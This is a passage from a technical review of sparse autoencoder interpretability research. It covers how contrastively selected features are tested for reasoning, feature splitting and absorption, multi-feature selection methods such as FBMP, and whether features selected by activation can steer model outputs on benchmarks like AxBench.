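A positive control, a feature that researchers already have good reason to trust, would help here, but Ma and colleagues report none. A good choice would be something like the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to a misspelling only in code. If a comparable feature in Gemma 3 passed both tests, the failure of all 248 candidates would be stronger evidence against them. If it failed, the protocol would be too strict to support much of a conclusion. The insertion test makes sense for reasoning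 only because three words can't contain a chain of reasoning, so a feature for French or the Golden Gate Bridge would be a poor control. Inserting three French words or the bridge's name should activate it.

It would also help to run the insertion test on 100 random features. The test uses the tokens on which a feature is most active, so many features would probably respond. The comparison would show whether the supposed reasoning features depend on words more than most features do.

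The choice of text limited what the search could find. Each passage had at most 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, enough for the opening of a solution but not for a long deduction. The search compared these passages with general web text, so first-person planning language easily separated the two sets. A comparison with other first-person writing might have excluded many of the "First, I need to" features before testing. The results are therefore evidence about features chosen with a loose contrast, and a better feature might have ranked lower in the same dictionary.

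Ma and colleagues note two ways their tests could miss reasoning. A feature might respond both to a cue and to the reasoning that usually comes with it. The insertion test would class that feature as token-driven, so it would never reach the paraphrase test. Reasoning might also be spread across many features, as their theory assumes, and then no test of single features could find it.

### Steering results and later tests

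Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three s1K features at layer 22, one at a time, again at twice their maximum activation. On AIME 2024, the unsteered model solved 8 of 30 problems, and the steered model solved 6, 3 and 8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The changes are described as minimal in the paper's abstract, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% that guessing would give. Drops that large suggest that the intervention damaged the model, so the result is weak evidence about what the features represent. It also doesn't contradict the gains in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, because Galichin and colleagues screened 46 features for ones that helped, whereas Ma and colleagues took the top three by score.

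He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, although they do not present it as a reply. They used a much tighter contrast, giving six models the same 1,000 school mathematics questions, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. They compared activations as the model began its answer and, from the features with the largest differences, kept those that improved accuracy when amplified. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying one feature at the first generation step raised accuracy on new questions from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached with a step-by-step prompt.

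They also tested whether the feature merely follows reasoning words. One prompt asked the model to restate the problem with "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but to do no calculation before giving the answer. The feature was less active with this prompt than with a direct one, but it was strongly active with several differently worded prompts that did encourage reasoning. These results count against the idea that the feature responds to reasoning words in the instruction. The other claims lacked this kind of control.

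This doesn't establish that the feature represents reasoning. The model had not yet written anything, so the feature could mean that a worked answer is about to begin. He and colleagues describe it as a signal of a reasoning mode, not a predictor of correct answers. The improvement in answers may come from the written steps, and steering did lengthen the average response from 17 tokens to 83. A feature that starts worked answers is a useful discovery, but it would not meet the three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature, because its activation peaks early and then fades instead of lasting through the reasoning that follows.

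One of their results is harder to explain by treating the features as a switch. When they suppressed the top 25 features in Qwen3-4B throughout its step-by-step answers, accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the answers stayed about the same length. Suppressing 25 other features equally strongly would show how much of this drop came from general damage to the model.

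In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow up directly on the work of Ma and colleagues. They suspected that the problem comes from encoding one token at a time, so they trained autoencoders on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) similarly argues that single-token features are a poor match for properties of a whole reasoning step, such as whether it is correct.

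Wang and colleagues searched for features for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, in a Qwen model. They set each feature's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of unrelated documents. A language model then rewrote 100 new passages for each kind of reasoning in two ways, once without the usual cue words and once with the words but without the reasoning. The best chunk-level feature for backtracking detected 66% of the backtracking passages that lacked the cue words. Features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5% of them, no more than the threshold allowed on unrelated text.

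This supports the sceptical view of token-level features, but also shows that a feature can stay active through at least one demanding change of wording. The comparison is biased towards the chunk-level features, though, because the rewrites without cues removed the words that most activated the token-level features, and the rewrites without reasoning kept them. Nobody looked for the words that most activated the chunk-level features. The combined scores are also less impressive than the backtracking result. They average the detection rate on the rewrites without cues and the rejection rate on the rewrites without reasoning, so a feature that is never active gets 50%. The token-level features scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of the chunk-level method scored 59.2% to 64.0%.

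The form of a text can accompany a concept, just as particular words can. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examined features that separate good from bad reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only word counts did about as well as the features, with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out examples. Three facts about form (the length, whether the reasoning section ended properly and whether there was a boxed answer) gave an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so a feature for finished solutions could easily be mistaken for a feature for good reasoning. Comparing only complete solutions, good and bad, would reveal this mistake, while inserting "wait" into ordinary text would not.

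Refusal raises the same problem, because models tend to decline requests in stock phrases. Ma and colleagues did not test refusal features, but they cite earlier work in which features that predicted and influenced refusals also correlated with particular refusal phrases. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a control has to preserve whatever should stay the same according to the claim. Controls for a supposed refusal feature would therefore include refusals in unfamiliar words, which should activate it, and helpful answers that contain stock phrases ("I'm sorry to hear that, here is how to fix it"), which should not.

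## What does the ranking miss when a concept is spread over several features?

Contrastive scores rate features one at a time, so they work best when the dictionary has a single feature for the concept, but it often has several. Each may cover a narrower version of the concept, or a broad feature may have gaps that more specific features fill. The ranking can then place relevant features low, and keeping more of the list may still leave them out.

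### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that represent the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct label is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts ending in phrases like "dog has the first letter:" and encoded the activation vector at "dog" with public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The best features in every dictionary performed worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained to read the first letter directly from the activation vector.

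In one dictionary, the concept of starting with the letter L was split between two features, one active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital "L". This division of one concept among several narrower features is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues consider it fairly harmless here, because both features are easy to find and the finer distinction is useful for some purposes.

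In another dictionary, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on every word in a list of words beginning with S except "short". The model can spell "short", and the probe could detect the S in the activation vector. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, was active instead.

Feature 1085 supplied the missing letter. Its decoder direction had only about a fifth of 6510's similarity to the probe's S direction, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it on "short" damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from its decoder direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

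This is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader feature's role and the broad one fails to activate where it should. It is harder to notice than splitting. Someone looking for the letter S would probably pass over feature 1085, because its strongest examples all contain the word "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested.

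### Why training favours absorption

Absorption lets the autoencoder describe the same activation vector with less total activation. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is s + t on "short" and s on other words beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which δ, between 0 and 1, measures the degree of absorption:

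| Feature | Encoder column | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | s − δt | s |
| "short" | t | t + δs |

On "short", the broad feature's activation is 1 − δ and the narrow feature's is 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)s + (t + δs), which equals s + t for every δ. Reconstruction is always perfect, but the activations add up to 2 − δ. If p₁ is the frequency of "short" and p₂ the frequency of other words beginning with S, the average penalty is

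p₁(2 − δ) + p₂

which is lowest at δ = 1, when the broad feature is completely silent on "short". With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.20, full absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in accuracy.

In the derivation, the narrow feature's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which is not possible in many autoencoders. If the length were fixed at 1, the feature's activation would have to rise to √2, and the total on "short" would be about 1.41, still well below 2.

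The derivation compares dictionaries of one form, so it doesn't prove that training will find the absorbed solution. However, training did find it in a small simulation. An autoencoder with four features recovered four artificial concepts cleanly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the pattern in the table.

A looser link between the concepts caused partial absorption. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature still activated on inputs with both concepts, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. Scores that count only whether a feature is active would not reflect this drop, but scores based on activation strength would.

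Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity doesn't eliminate absorption, which was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features per token. Allowing more active features made the first-letter features miss fewer cases but produce more false positives.

### Effects on the scores

Splitting can push every correct feature below a mediocre one. Suppose a dictionary has no general feature for sport but has ten for individual sports, each active on a different tenth of the concept prompts and on no contrastive prompts. It also has a feature for competition, active on 60% of the sports texts and on 30% of the others, which include elections and business rivalries. If each feature has a fixed activation whenever it is active, the scores are:

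| Score | One sport | Competition | All ten sports together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency difference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed ratio, ε = 0.01 | 11 | 2.0 | 101 |

Three of the four scores rank the competition feature above all ten sports features, even though the ten together identify the concept perfectly. The minimum AUC of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues required would have excluded all ten. The smoothed ratio ranks the ten above competition, but if the dictionary split sport among a hundred features, each would score 2.0, the same as competition.

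Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature can still rank first. If narrower features absorb a fifth of the words beginning with S, the broad feature's coverage of single-word prompts falls from 100% to 80%, and its F1 from 1 to 0.89. The errors are systematic, since the feature will miss an absorbed word such as "short" every time. From the scores alone, they could be mistaken for a little noise in a good feature.

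Longer prompts can hide the gap. If a sentence has three words beginning with S, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being absorbed, the broad feature misses all three in only 0.8% of sentences, so with maximum pooling it would look almost perfect. The gap would appear only when someone used the feature to label individual words.

### Why keeping the top k may not help

The obvious remedy is to keep several features and count the concept as present if any of them is active. But the features that score highest individually may all cover the same prompts. Suppose there are ten concept prompts and three features with no false alarms:

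- P is active on prompts 1 to 6, with an F1 of 0.75.
- Q is active on prompts 1 to 5, with an F1 of 0.67.
- R is active on prompts 7 to 10, with an F1 of 0.57.

The two top-ranked features, P and Q, together cover six prompts, the same six that P covers alone. P and R together cover all ten. With real features, adding a redundant one can also make the group worse by introducing new false positives.

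*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two collections of labelled images. CUB has bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, which turn each image into a single vector.

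They compared taking the top k features by individual F1 with a sequential method called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which looks for features that cover what earlier choices missed:

1. Record each feature as active or inactive on every image, ignoring its strength.
2. Start with a list of all the images that have the attribute.
3. Select the feature that best matches the list.
4. Cross off the images on which that feature is active.
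5. Combine the feature with those already selected, counting the attribute as present if any of them is active.
6. If the combination's F1 on the original labels has improved, keep the feature and return to step 3. Otherwise, discard it and stop. The search also stops at a maximum of k features.

In the example, FBMP selects P first and crosses off prompts 1 to 6. Q matches none of the remaining prompts and R matches them exactly, so FBMP selects R second.

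For step 3, Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5

A feature that misses many images can still be useful because later features can cover them, but later features can't remove a false positive. With β = 1 (ordinary F1), the search improves quickly at first and then tends to stall.

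FBMP scored much higher than the naive method on COCO images encoded with CLIP. These results are for a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of features so that the smaller groups also reconstruct the input. At k = 10, the naive method scored 0.08 with 256 features and 0.16 with 2,048, while FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40. These are F1 scores minus what the same method achieves with an untrained autoencoder, which corrects for the chance matches that any large dictionary offers. As k grew, the naive scores fell steadily and FBMP's stayed about the same.

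Part of this gap arises because the naive method has to use all ten features, while FBMP can stop after two or three, and its stopping rule keeps F1 from falling on the labels it is using. Comparing FBMP with up to three features against the single best feature is a better test of whether several features are useful. FBMP consistently did better in that comparison on both image collections, though by less for some autoencoder designs. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features on CUB, half the attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten.

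FBMP chooses one feature at a time, so it can miss the best combination. Step 3 also counts a feature's activity on images already crossed off as an error, although this overlap does no harm once the features are combined. FBMP may therefore choose a narrower feature over one that covers all the remaining images and many earlier ones.

### What "any of these" cannot express

Counting a concept as present when any of its features is active works for a concept made of kinds, such as sports, but not for one made of parts. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a striped belly, which a dictionary might represent with one feature for stripes and another for the belly. The first could be active on striped wings and the second on a plain belly, so identifying a striped belly requires both. Even then, both could be active on a bird with striped wings and a plain belly.

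One of their examples appears to show this problem. For the concept "orange upperparts", three of the four highest-activating images showed birds with orange underparts. The selected features apparently represented the colour but not its location.

FBMP also can't find a concept that the dictionary lacks. None of the four top images for purple underparts had the attribute. Few birds in CUB have purple underparts, so the researchers think the autoencoder had too few examples to learn a feature for them.

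Features may match the labels on images better without following the attribute itself. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make thousands of pairs that differed in a single respect, such as a spotted breast replacing a solid one or a car removed from a street, and checked whether the selected features switched on or off accordingly. For one autoencoder design on CUB, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra features presumably matched things that tend to accompany the attributes.

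### Choosing features jointly

Logistic regression can use all the candidate features at once. It gives each feature a weight β, adds up the weighted activations and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present. Unlike FBMP, it can represent both OR and AND combinations. If two features have weights of 1 and activations of 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 on the sum requires at least one active feature, and a threshold of 1.5 requires both.

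Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use a sparse version to find features that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil comments at city council meetings. After filtering out noisy features, they select in four steps:

1. Rescale each feature's activations to a common spread, then calculate the absolute difference between its means on the two classes.
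2. Keep the features with the largest differences, trying cut-offs of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the survivors, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and rank the features by the size of their weights.
4. Rank each feature by its median position across the different fits.

The penalty in step 3 sets many weights to zero. A feature that repeats information from another barely improves the fit, so the regression tends to drop one of them. The median position matters because the penalty distorts the weights, which also depend on how many candidates are in the fit. A feature that ranks 3rd, 5th and 4th is a safer choice than one that ranks 1st, 40th and 60th.

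Step 2 still ranks features individually, so it can discard a narrow but useful feature before the regression is run. In the sports example, each of the ten features has a standardised difference of 0.46, against 0.60 for competition. They would probably make a cut-off of 256 but might not make one of 16. When two features are nearly identical, which one the regression keeps can also be almost arbitrary, and the one it drops may represent the concept just as well.

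Because large weights don't rule out confounds, Feldman and colleagues read descriptions of the top features and selected by hand those that consistently ranked high and were clearly related to the concept. They found that some features represented particular linguistic markers and others broader topics, as one might expect for a concept as varied as civility.

Regression can also test for splitting. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the k most heavily weighted features and measured how much F1 rose when they increased k by one. They counted a rise of more than 0.03 as a split. For the letter L, the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01.

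The test is less useful for absorption. If hundreds of features for individual words have each absorbed a small part of "starts with S", adding the "short" feature fills only one gap. Each addition would raise F1 too little to count as a split, and adding a few features would leave most of the gaps.

### Several features as a space

Appapogu and colleagues combined features differently for concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They chose up to 16 features by individual Matthews correlation, so the groups could also contain redundant features. They treated the features' decoder directions as the axes of a space, drew random points from it, and moved the model's internal state towards each point while the model answered unrelated prompts. A language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, read fluently, followed the instructions and covered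 a variety of members. The overall score runs from 0 to 2.

On Gemma-3-1B, the feature groups averaged 0.99. A single direction, the difference between the mean activation vectors with and without the concept, did about as well at 1.04. The best method, which used a space centred on the mean activation vector for the concept, scored 1.59. The feature groups also scored lower than the single direction for variety (1.18 against 1.42), although both results varied considerably between runs.

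This is weak evidence against the features themselves, because their space was centred on zero and the choice of centre matters a great deal. Even sampling in random directions around the concept's mean scored 1.39 on this model. The random points could also include negative amounts of a feature, although an autoencoder's activations are never negative. With 16 features, the chance that all the amounts are positive is 1 in 65,536. A fairer test would activate one or two features at a time, as the dictionary does, and check whether one produced birds and another mammals.

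### When one feature seems to be enough

Some concepts have a clear feature of their own. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) used difference of means to rank features for Python code and French text in two dictionaries of 65,536 features, both trained on the same layer of Qwen3-8B. For both concepts and in both dictionaries, the top feature was strongly active on the concept and inactive elsewhere. Ablating up to ten of the top features at once had almost no effect on text without the concept.

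The researchers picked these two concepts by hand, and their broader tests were less encouraging. They measured how accurately the best single feature from each of two dictionaries could classify texts in eight datasets. One dictionary used the usual encoder, whose activations grow with the length of the activation vector. The other used an encoder that depends mainly on the vector's direction. The biographies below come from three datasets, so their accuracies appear as ranges.

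| What the feature had to identify | Usual encoder | Direction-based encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Programming language | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Occupation in a biography | 0.56–0.67 | 0.76–0.86 |
| Product category of a review | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| News topic | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The low scores for the usual encoder are consistent with the result for French and Python, because a feature can be specific to French without being sensitive to it. Another possible reason is that other languages lack a feature this good.

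The two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so how widely a concept is spread depends partly on the autoencoder. Using five features instead of one raised average accuracy from 0.67 to 0.79 with the usual encoder, and from 0.82 to 0.88 with the other. Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the difference to features that the usual encoder never learned, because much of its dictionary responded to long activation vectors.

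The image results suggest that concepts with a distinctive appearance are easier to pick out. Klotz and colleagues found that for giraffes, both the single best feature and the FBMP group picked out four correct images, whether the dictionary had 256 or 2,048 features. For horses, the top images from both methods included a dog and a bench with the larger dictionary. With the smaller one, the single feature's top images still included a dog, while the FBMP group picked out four horses.

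One feature therefore seems most likely to be enough for a concept that is common in the training data and looks much the same wherever it occurs, such as French, Python or a giraffe. One may also be enough for sentiment, at least in product reviews. Several features are more likely to be necessary for a category with many different members, a combination of parts, or a judgement such as civility that rests on several kinds of evidence. Several would also be necessary for reasoning if it varies along many directions, as Ma and colleagues assume.

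Even the French feature may have gaps. Every distinctively French word implies French, just as "short" implies S, so features for individual words could absorb part of its role. Tests on whole texts would rarely reveal these gaps, because other words would still activate the French feature. The gaps could make it harder to find the French words in a sentence that mixes two languages, though they would have little effect on deciding whether a document is in French.

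## Can a feature selected by its activations change what the model does?

Contrastive scores depend only on the encoder, while steering uses the decoder direction. Two features with identical encoder weights would therefore get the same score under any contrastive formula, even if their decoder directions were opposite and steering with them had opposite effects.

In practice, training links a feature's encoder and decoder weights. The decoder direction has to help reconstruct the activation vectors on which the feature is active, so it usually resembles something those vectors contain. But the training objective doesn't measure how that direction affects later layers. It may have no effect on them, or they may use it to predict what comes next. For example, a feature that is active on the word "primary" might make the model write "school".

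### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured detection and influence separately. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes. They found these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to the decoder direction. That step normally turns an internal state into a score for every possible next token.

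The input score is based on up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. It is the share of the most active tokens, one from each sentence, that are also among the 20 promoted tokens. The score is high if the feature promotes the same tokens that activate it.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. Among the 20 promoted tokens, they find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and calculate

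P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without it

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a token in 1,000th place keeps 99.6% of its probability. The score is therefore close to the probability of the likeliest promoted token. Before the intervention this is near zero on a neutral prompt, so a single run of the model is enough to estimate the score.

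Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the contrast. A feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and promotes variants of that word, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying the feature a little changed nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" but is not active on that word, so its input score is 0. Its output score is 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

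Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most scored high on either input or output and near zero on the other. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and many in between scored low on both. A contrastive search in an early layer is therefore likely to find features that steer poorly, even if they separate the prompts well.

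A few features scored high on both, but steering with even these often pushed the model towards a neighbouring word. One feature is active on "contact" and promotes it most strongly, but steering with that feature made the model write "lenses", which was further down the list of the 20 words it promotes most.

A feature with a low output score may still influence the model. The logit lens skips all the layers between the feature and the output, so it is a poor measure of a feature that works through those layers. A feature for code errors or formal style could also change a whole answer without making any of 20 particular tokens likely after "In my experience,".

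### AxBench and the effect of filtering

In their first steering test, Arad and colleagues counted how many of the 20 promoted tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was about 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9, while random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. The test is a little circular because it and the output score depend on the same tokens. Their second test used outside judgements of the text.

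That test was AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025. It has 500 concepts for each layer it covers, and each concept is a machine-written description of the texts that activate one feature. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature for alcohol, for example, the model scored 1.5 for an answer that correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

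AxBench found that features steer models less effectively than simple baselines do. The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, including two later results. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
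| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means, used as a direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| The feature that supplied the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The feature with the best ROC-AUC | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The ROC-AUC row reports the simplest form of contrastive selection, which uses labelled examples of each concept to pick the one feature that best separates the two sets of prompts. In this benchmark, features picked this way steered the model no better than features picked because their descriptions matched the concept.

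Filtering by output score raised the results to 2.9 and 3.4 times AxBench's published figures for features, roughly the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report. But their own unfiltered run already scored well above the published figures. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered results differ from AxBench's because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. With 500 concepts per layer, luck in sampling should mostly average out, so a consistent difference in how the two groups steered or judged seems more likely.

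The filter also changes which concepts are averaged, because each concept has only one feature and removing that feature removes the concept. The filtered scores cover only the remaining concepts, while the prompting and LoRA scores cover all 500. The output score can therefore flag features that won't steer well, using little compute, but it doesn't provide a better feature for the same concept.

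### Does a more interpretable feature steer better?

If detection and influence were closely linked, autoencoders whose features are easy to describe should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) tested this with 90 autoencoders for three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from 15 excerpts and then predict which of 14 others would activate it. They averaged the accuracy over 100 features per autoencoder and compared that average with the autoencoder's average AxBench score for steering.

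The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was stronger in the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 active features per token (0.54), and slightly negative in those with about 520, but these estimates are very uncertain because there were only 15 autoencoders at each level. All these figures compare whole autoencoders, so they do not show which of two features in the same autoencoder will steer better.

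For that, Wang and colleagues propose Δ token confidence, the change in how sure the model is of its next token when one feature is raised:

C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k likeliest tokens)

Δ token confidence = C with the feature raised − C without it

They use k = 1 and a neutral prompt. If raising a feature increases the probability of the most likely token from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They look for large changes in either direction, so a feature that makes the model much less certain can also qualify.

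This criterion doesn't involve a concept, so a feature that made the model write a comma in every context would score very well. The criterion can show that a feature influences the next token, but somebody still has to establish which concept, if any, that influence relates to.

Selecting by Δ token confidence did produce better steering scores than selecting by output score:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
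|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues give the average improvement over the output score as 52.52%, but the averages in the table imply 41%, 37% and 13%. Even these figures are probably too high. The team tried several cut-offs, some of which kept only a handful of features, and reported the best one for each autoencoder after seeing the steering results. Picking the best of several small groups raises the score even if the selection criterion is useless.

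The paper also reports that the link with interpretability disappears after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. That correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

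### Finding a better feature for the same concept

Gerlach keeps all 500 of AxBench's concepts at layer 31 and looks for other features when the obvious one steers poorly. For each concept, AxBench supplies 72 texts that contain it and 72 that do not. Gerlach ranks the features by two versions of the power score, one that favours rare features and one that favours frequent ones, and uses the logit lens to list the tokens each candidate promotes. The language model GPT-5.2 then uses these lists to discard candidates that do not fit the concept or that duplicate others, and ranks the rest by fit.

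The method combines the surviving features into one steering direction. It weights each feature in proportion to its mean activation on the concept prompts, then adjusts the weights so that no feature outweighs one the judge ranked higher. The judge sees only what each feature's decoder direction promotes, not the texts that activate the feature, so its judgments add some of the information that a contrastive score leaves out.

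Gerlach also sorts candidates by purity, the average strength with which a feature promotes its top tokens. For joy, one feature promotes "appreciate" and "hopefully" with an average strength of 18.3, and another promotes "celebration" and related words with an average of 100. Steering with the first made the model's sentences incoherent before any joy appeared, while steering with the second produced a coherent story about a village celebration. This is only one pair of examples, but calculating purity takes almost no compute.

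The combined direction scored 0.351 on AxBench, compared with 0.158 for difference of means and 0.140 for the standard feature baseline. According to SAELogits' *Results*, the website for Gerlach's project, the feature from which AxBench took the concept was in the steering direction for only 31 of the 500 concepts. The website presents this as evidence that features that detect a concept often fail to induce it.

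Part of that result has a simpler explanation. Gerlach reads activations at the last token of each text, so a feature that was active only on a word in the middle might never have become a candidate. The judge also had instructions to drop duplicates. The low overlap shows that the original feature is often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the feature cannot steer the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen had more success selecting features by their activations. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags with their calibrated F1 score, removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA. The method worked at both layer 17 and layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, although they had tuned it only on layer 32.

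Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output-score filter. This is the best evidence that a search based on activations alone can find features that influence the output. It conflicts with AxBench's result for ROC-AUC, but the two studies chose concepts differently. AxBench had to find a feature for each of 500 concepts, many very specific. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the 50 tags that their dictionary matched best, so their average excluded poorly represented concepts.

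Jørgensen and Hansen's tags are also simpler than AxBench's concepts. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long description of a feature's activations, and prompting also improved with the simpler labels. To separate the effect of selection from that of simpler labels, they gave the selected features their original machine-written labels. These features still steered better than random ones with the same kind of label, so easier concepts explain only part of the gain.

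The judge adds noise to all these comparisons. When an ornithology feature was raised, the model described Walt Disney as a plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge scored the answer zero on whether it included the concept. The method also doesn't work everywhere, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with it.

Prompting still outperforms every feature-based method on AxBench by a wide margin. This is unsurprising, since developers train these models to follow prompts, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage. Asking a model to mention baseball works better than steering it to do so, but steering matters here as a test of what a feature does.

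### How much comes from selection and how much from strength?

Steering a model with a feature can fail because it is the wrong feature or because the researcher raised its activation by the wrong amount. An increase that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large ruins the text. A method that tunes the strength for each feature can therefore seem to select features better than it does.

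Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature and used cross-validation, choosing the strength on some answers and scoring it on others. They say AxBench instead used one strength for all features, but Wang and colleagues, who say they follow AxBench, chose a strength for each concept. Whichever method AxBench used, tuning alone probably does not explain Jørgensen and Hansen's gain, because the 100 random features in their own comparison scored about as low as AxBench's features.

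On AxBench, Gerlach used one strength for all 500 concepts, chosen on a small separate set, so extra tuning cannot have produced the improvement from 0.140 to 0.351. But the 0.140 comes from AxBench's run. In Arad and colleagues' run, the unfiltered features scored 0.387 at the same layer of the same model, more than Gerlach's method. Without a run that includes both methods, it is hard to say how much the judge step improved on the standard features.

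Gerlach's tests on six emotions are more informative, because Gerlach ran all the methods for the thesis and reports each one with and without tuning. The scores are for Gemma 2 9B and combine the strength of the emotion with fluency on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Best strength for each emotion | One strength for all |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.606 | 0.549 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.688 | 0.672 |
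| Selected features, one layer | 0.702 | 0.624 |

At the same layer, the selected features beat difference of means by 0.10 with tuning and 0.07 without it. Tuning the strength raised the selected features' score by about 0.08, so selection and strength mattered about equally. When difference of means was applied at every layer, the selected features did slightly better than it with tuning and worse without it. The same reversal occurred in Llama 3.1 8B.

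As Gerlach increased the steering strength, more answers flipped from neutral to strongly emotional, rather than growing gradually more emotional. Most answers scored near 0 or near 1. This may be one reason the choice of strength matters so much. A strength just below the flipping point can make a good feature look useless.

### Features that predict errors without causing them

A steering benchmark measures whether a feature can add a topic to an answer. A harder test is whether a feature that predicts a model's behaviour also causes it. In an October 2026 audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues looked for features that predict when Gemma 3 1B and 4B will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly.

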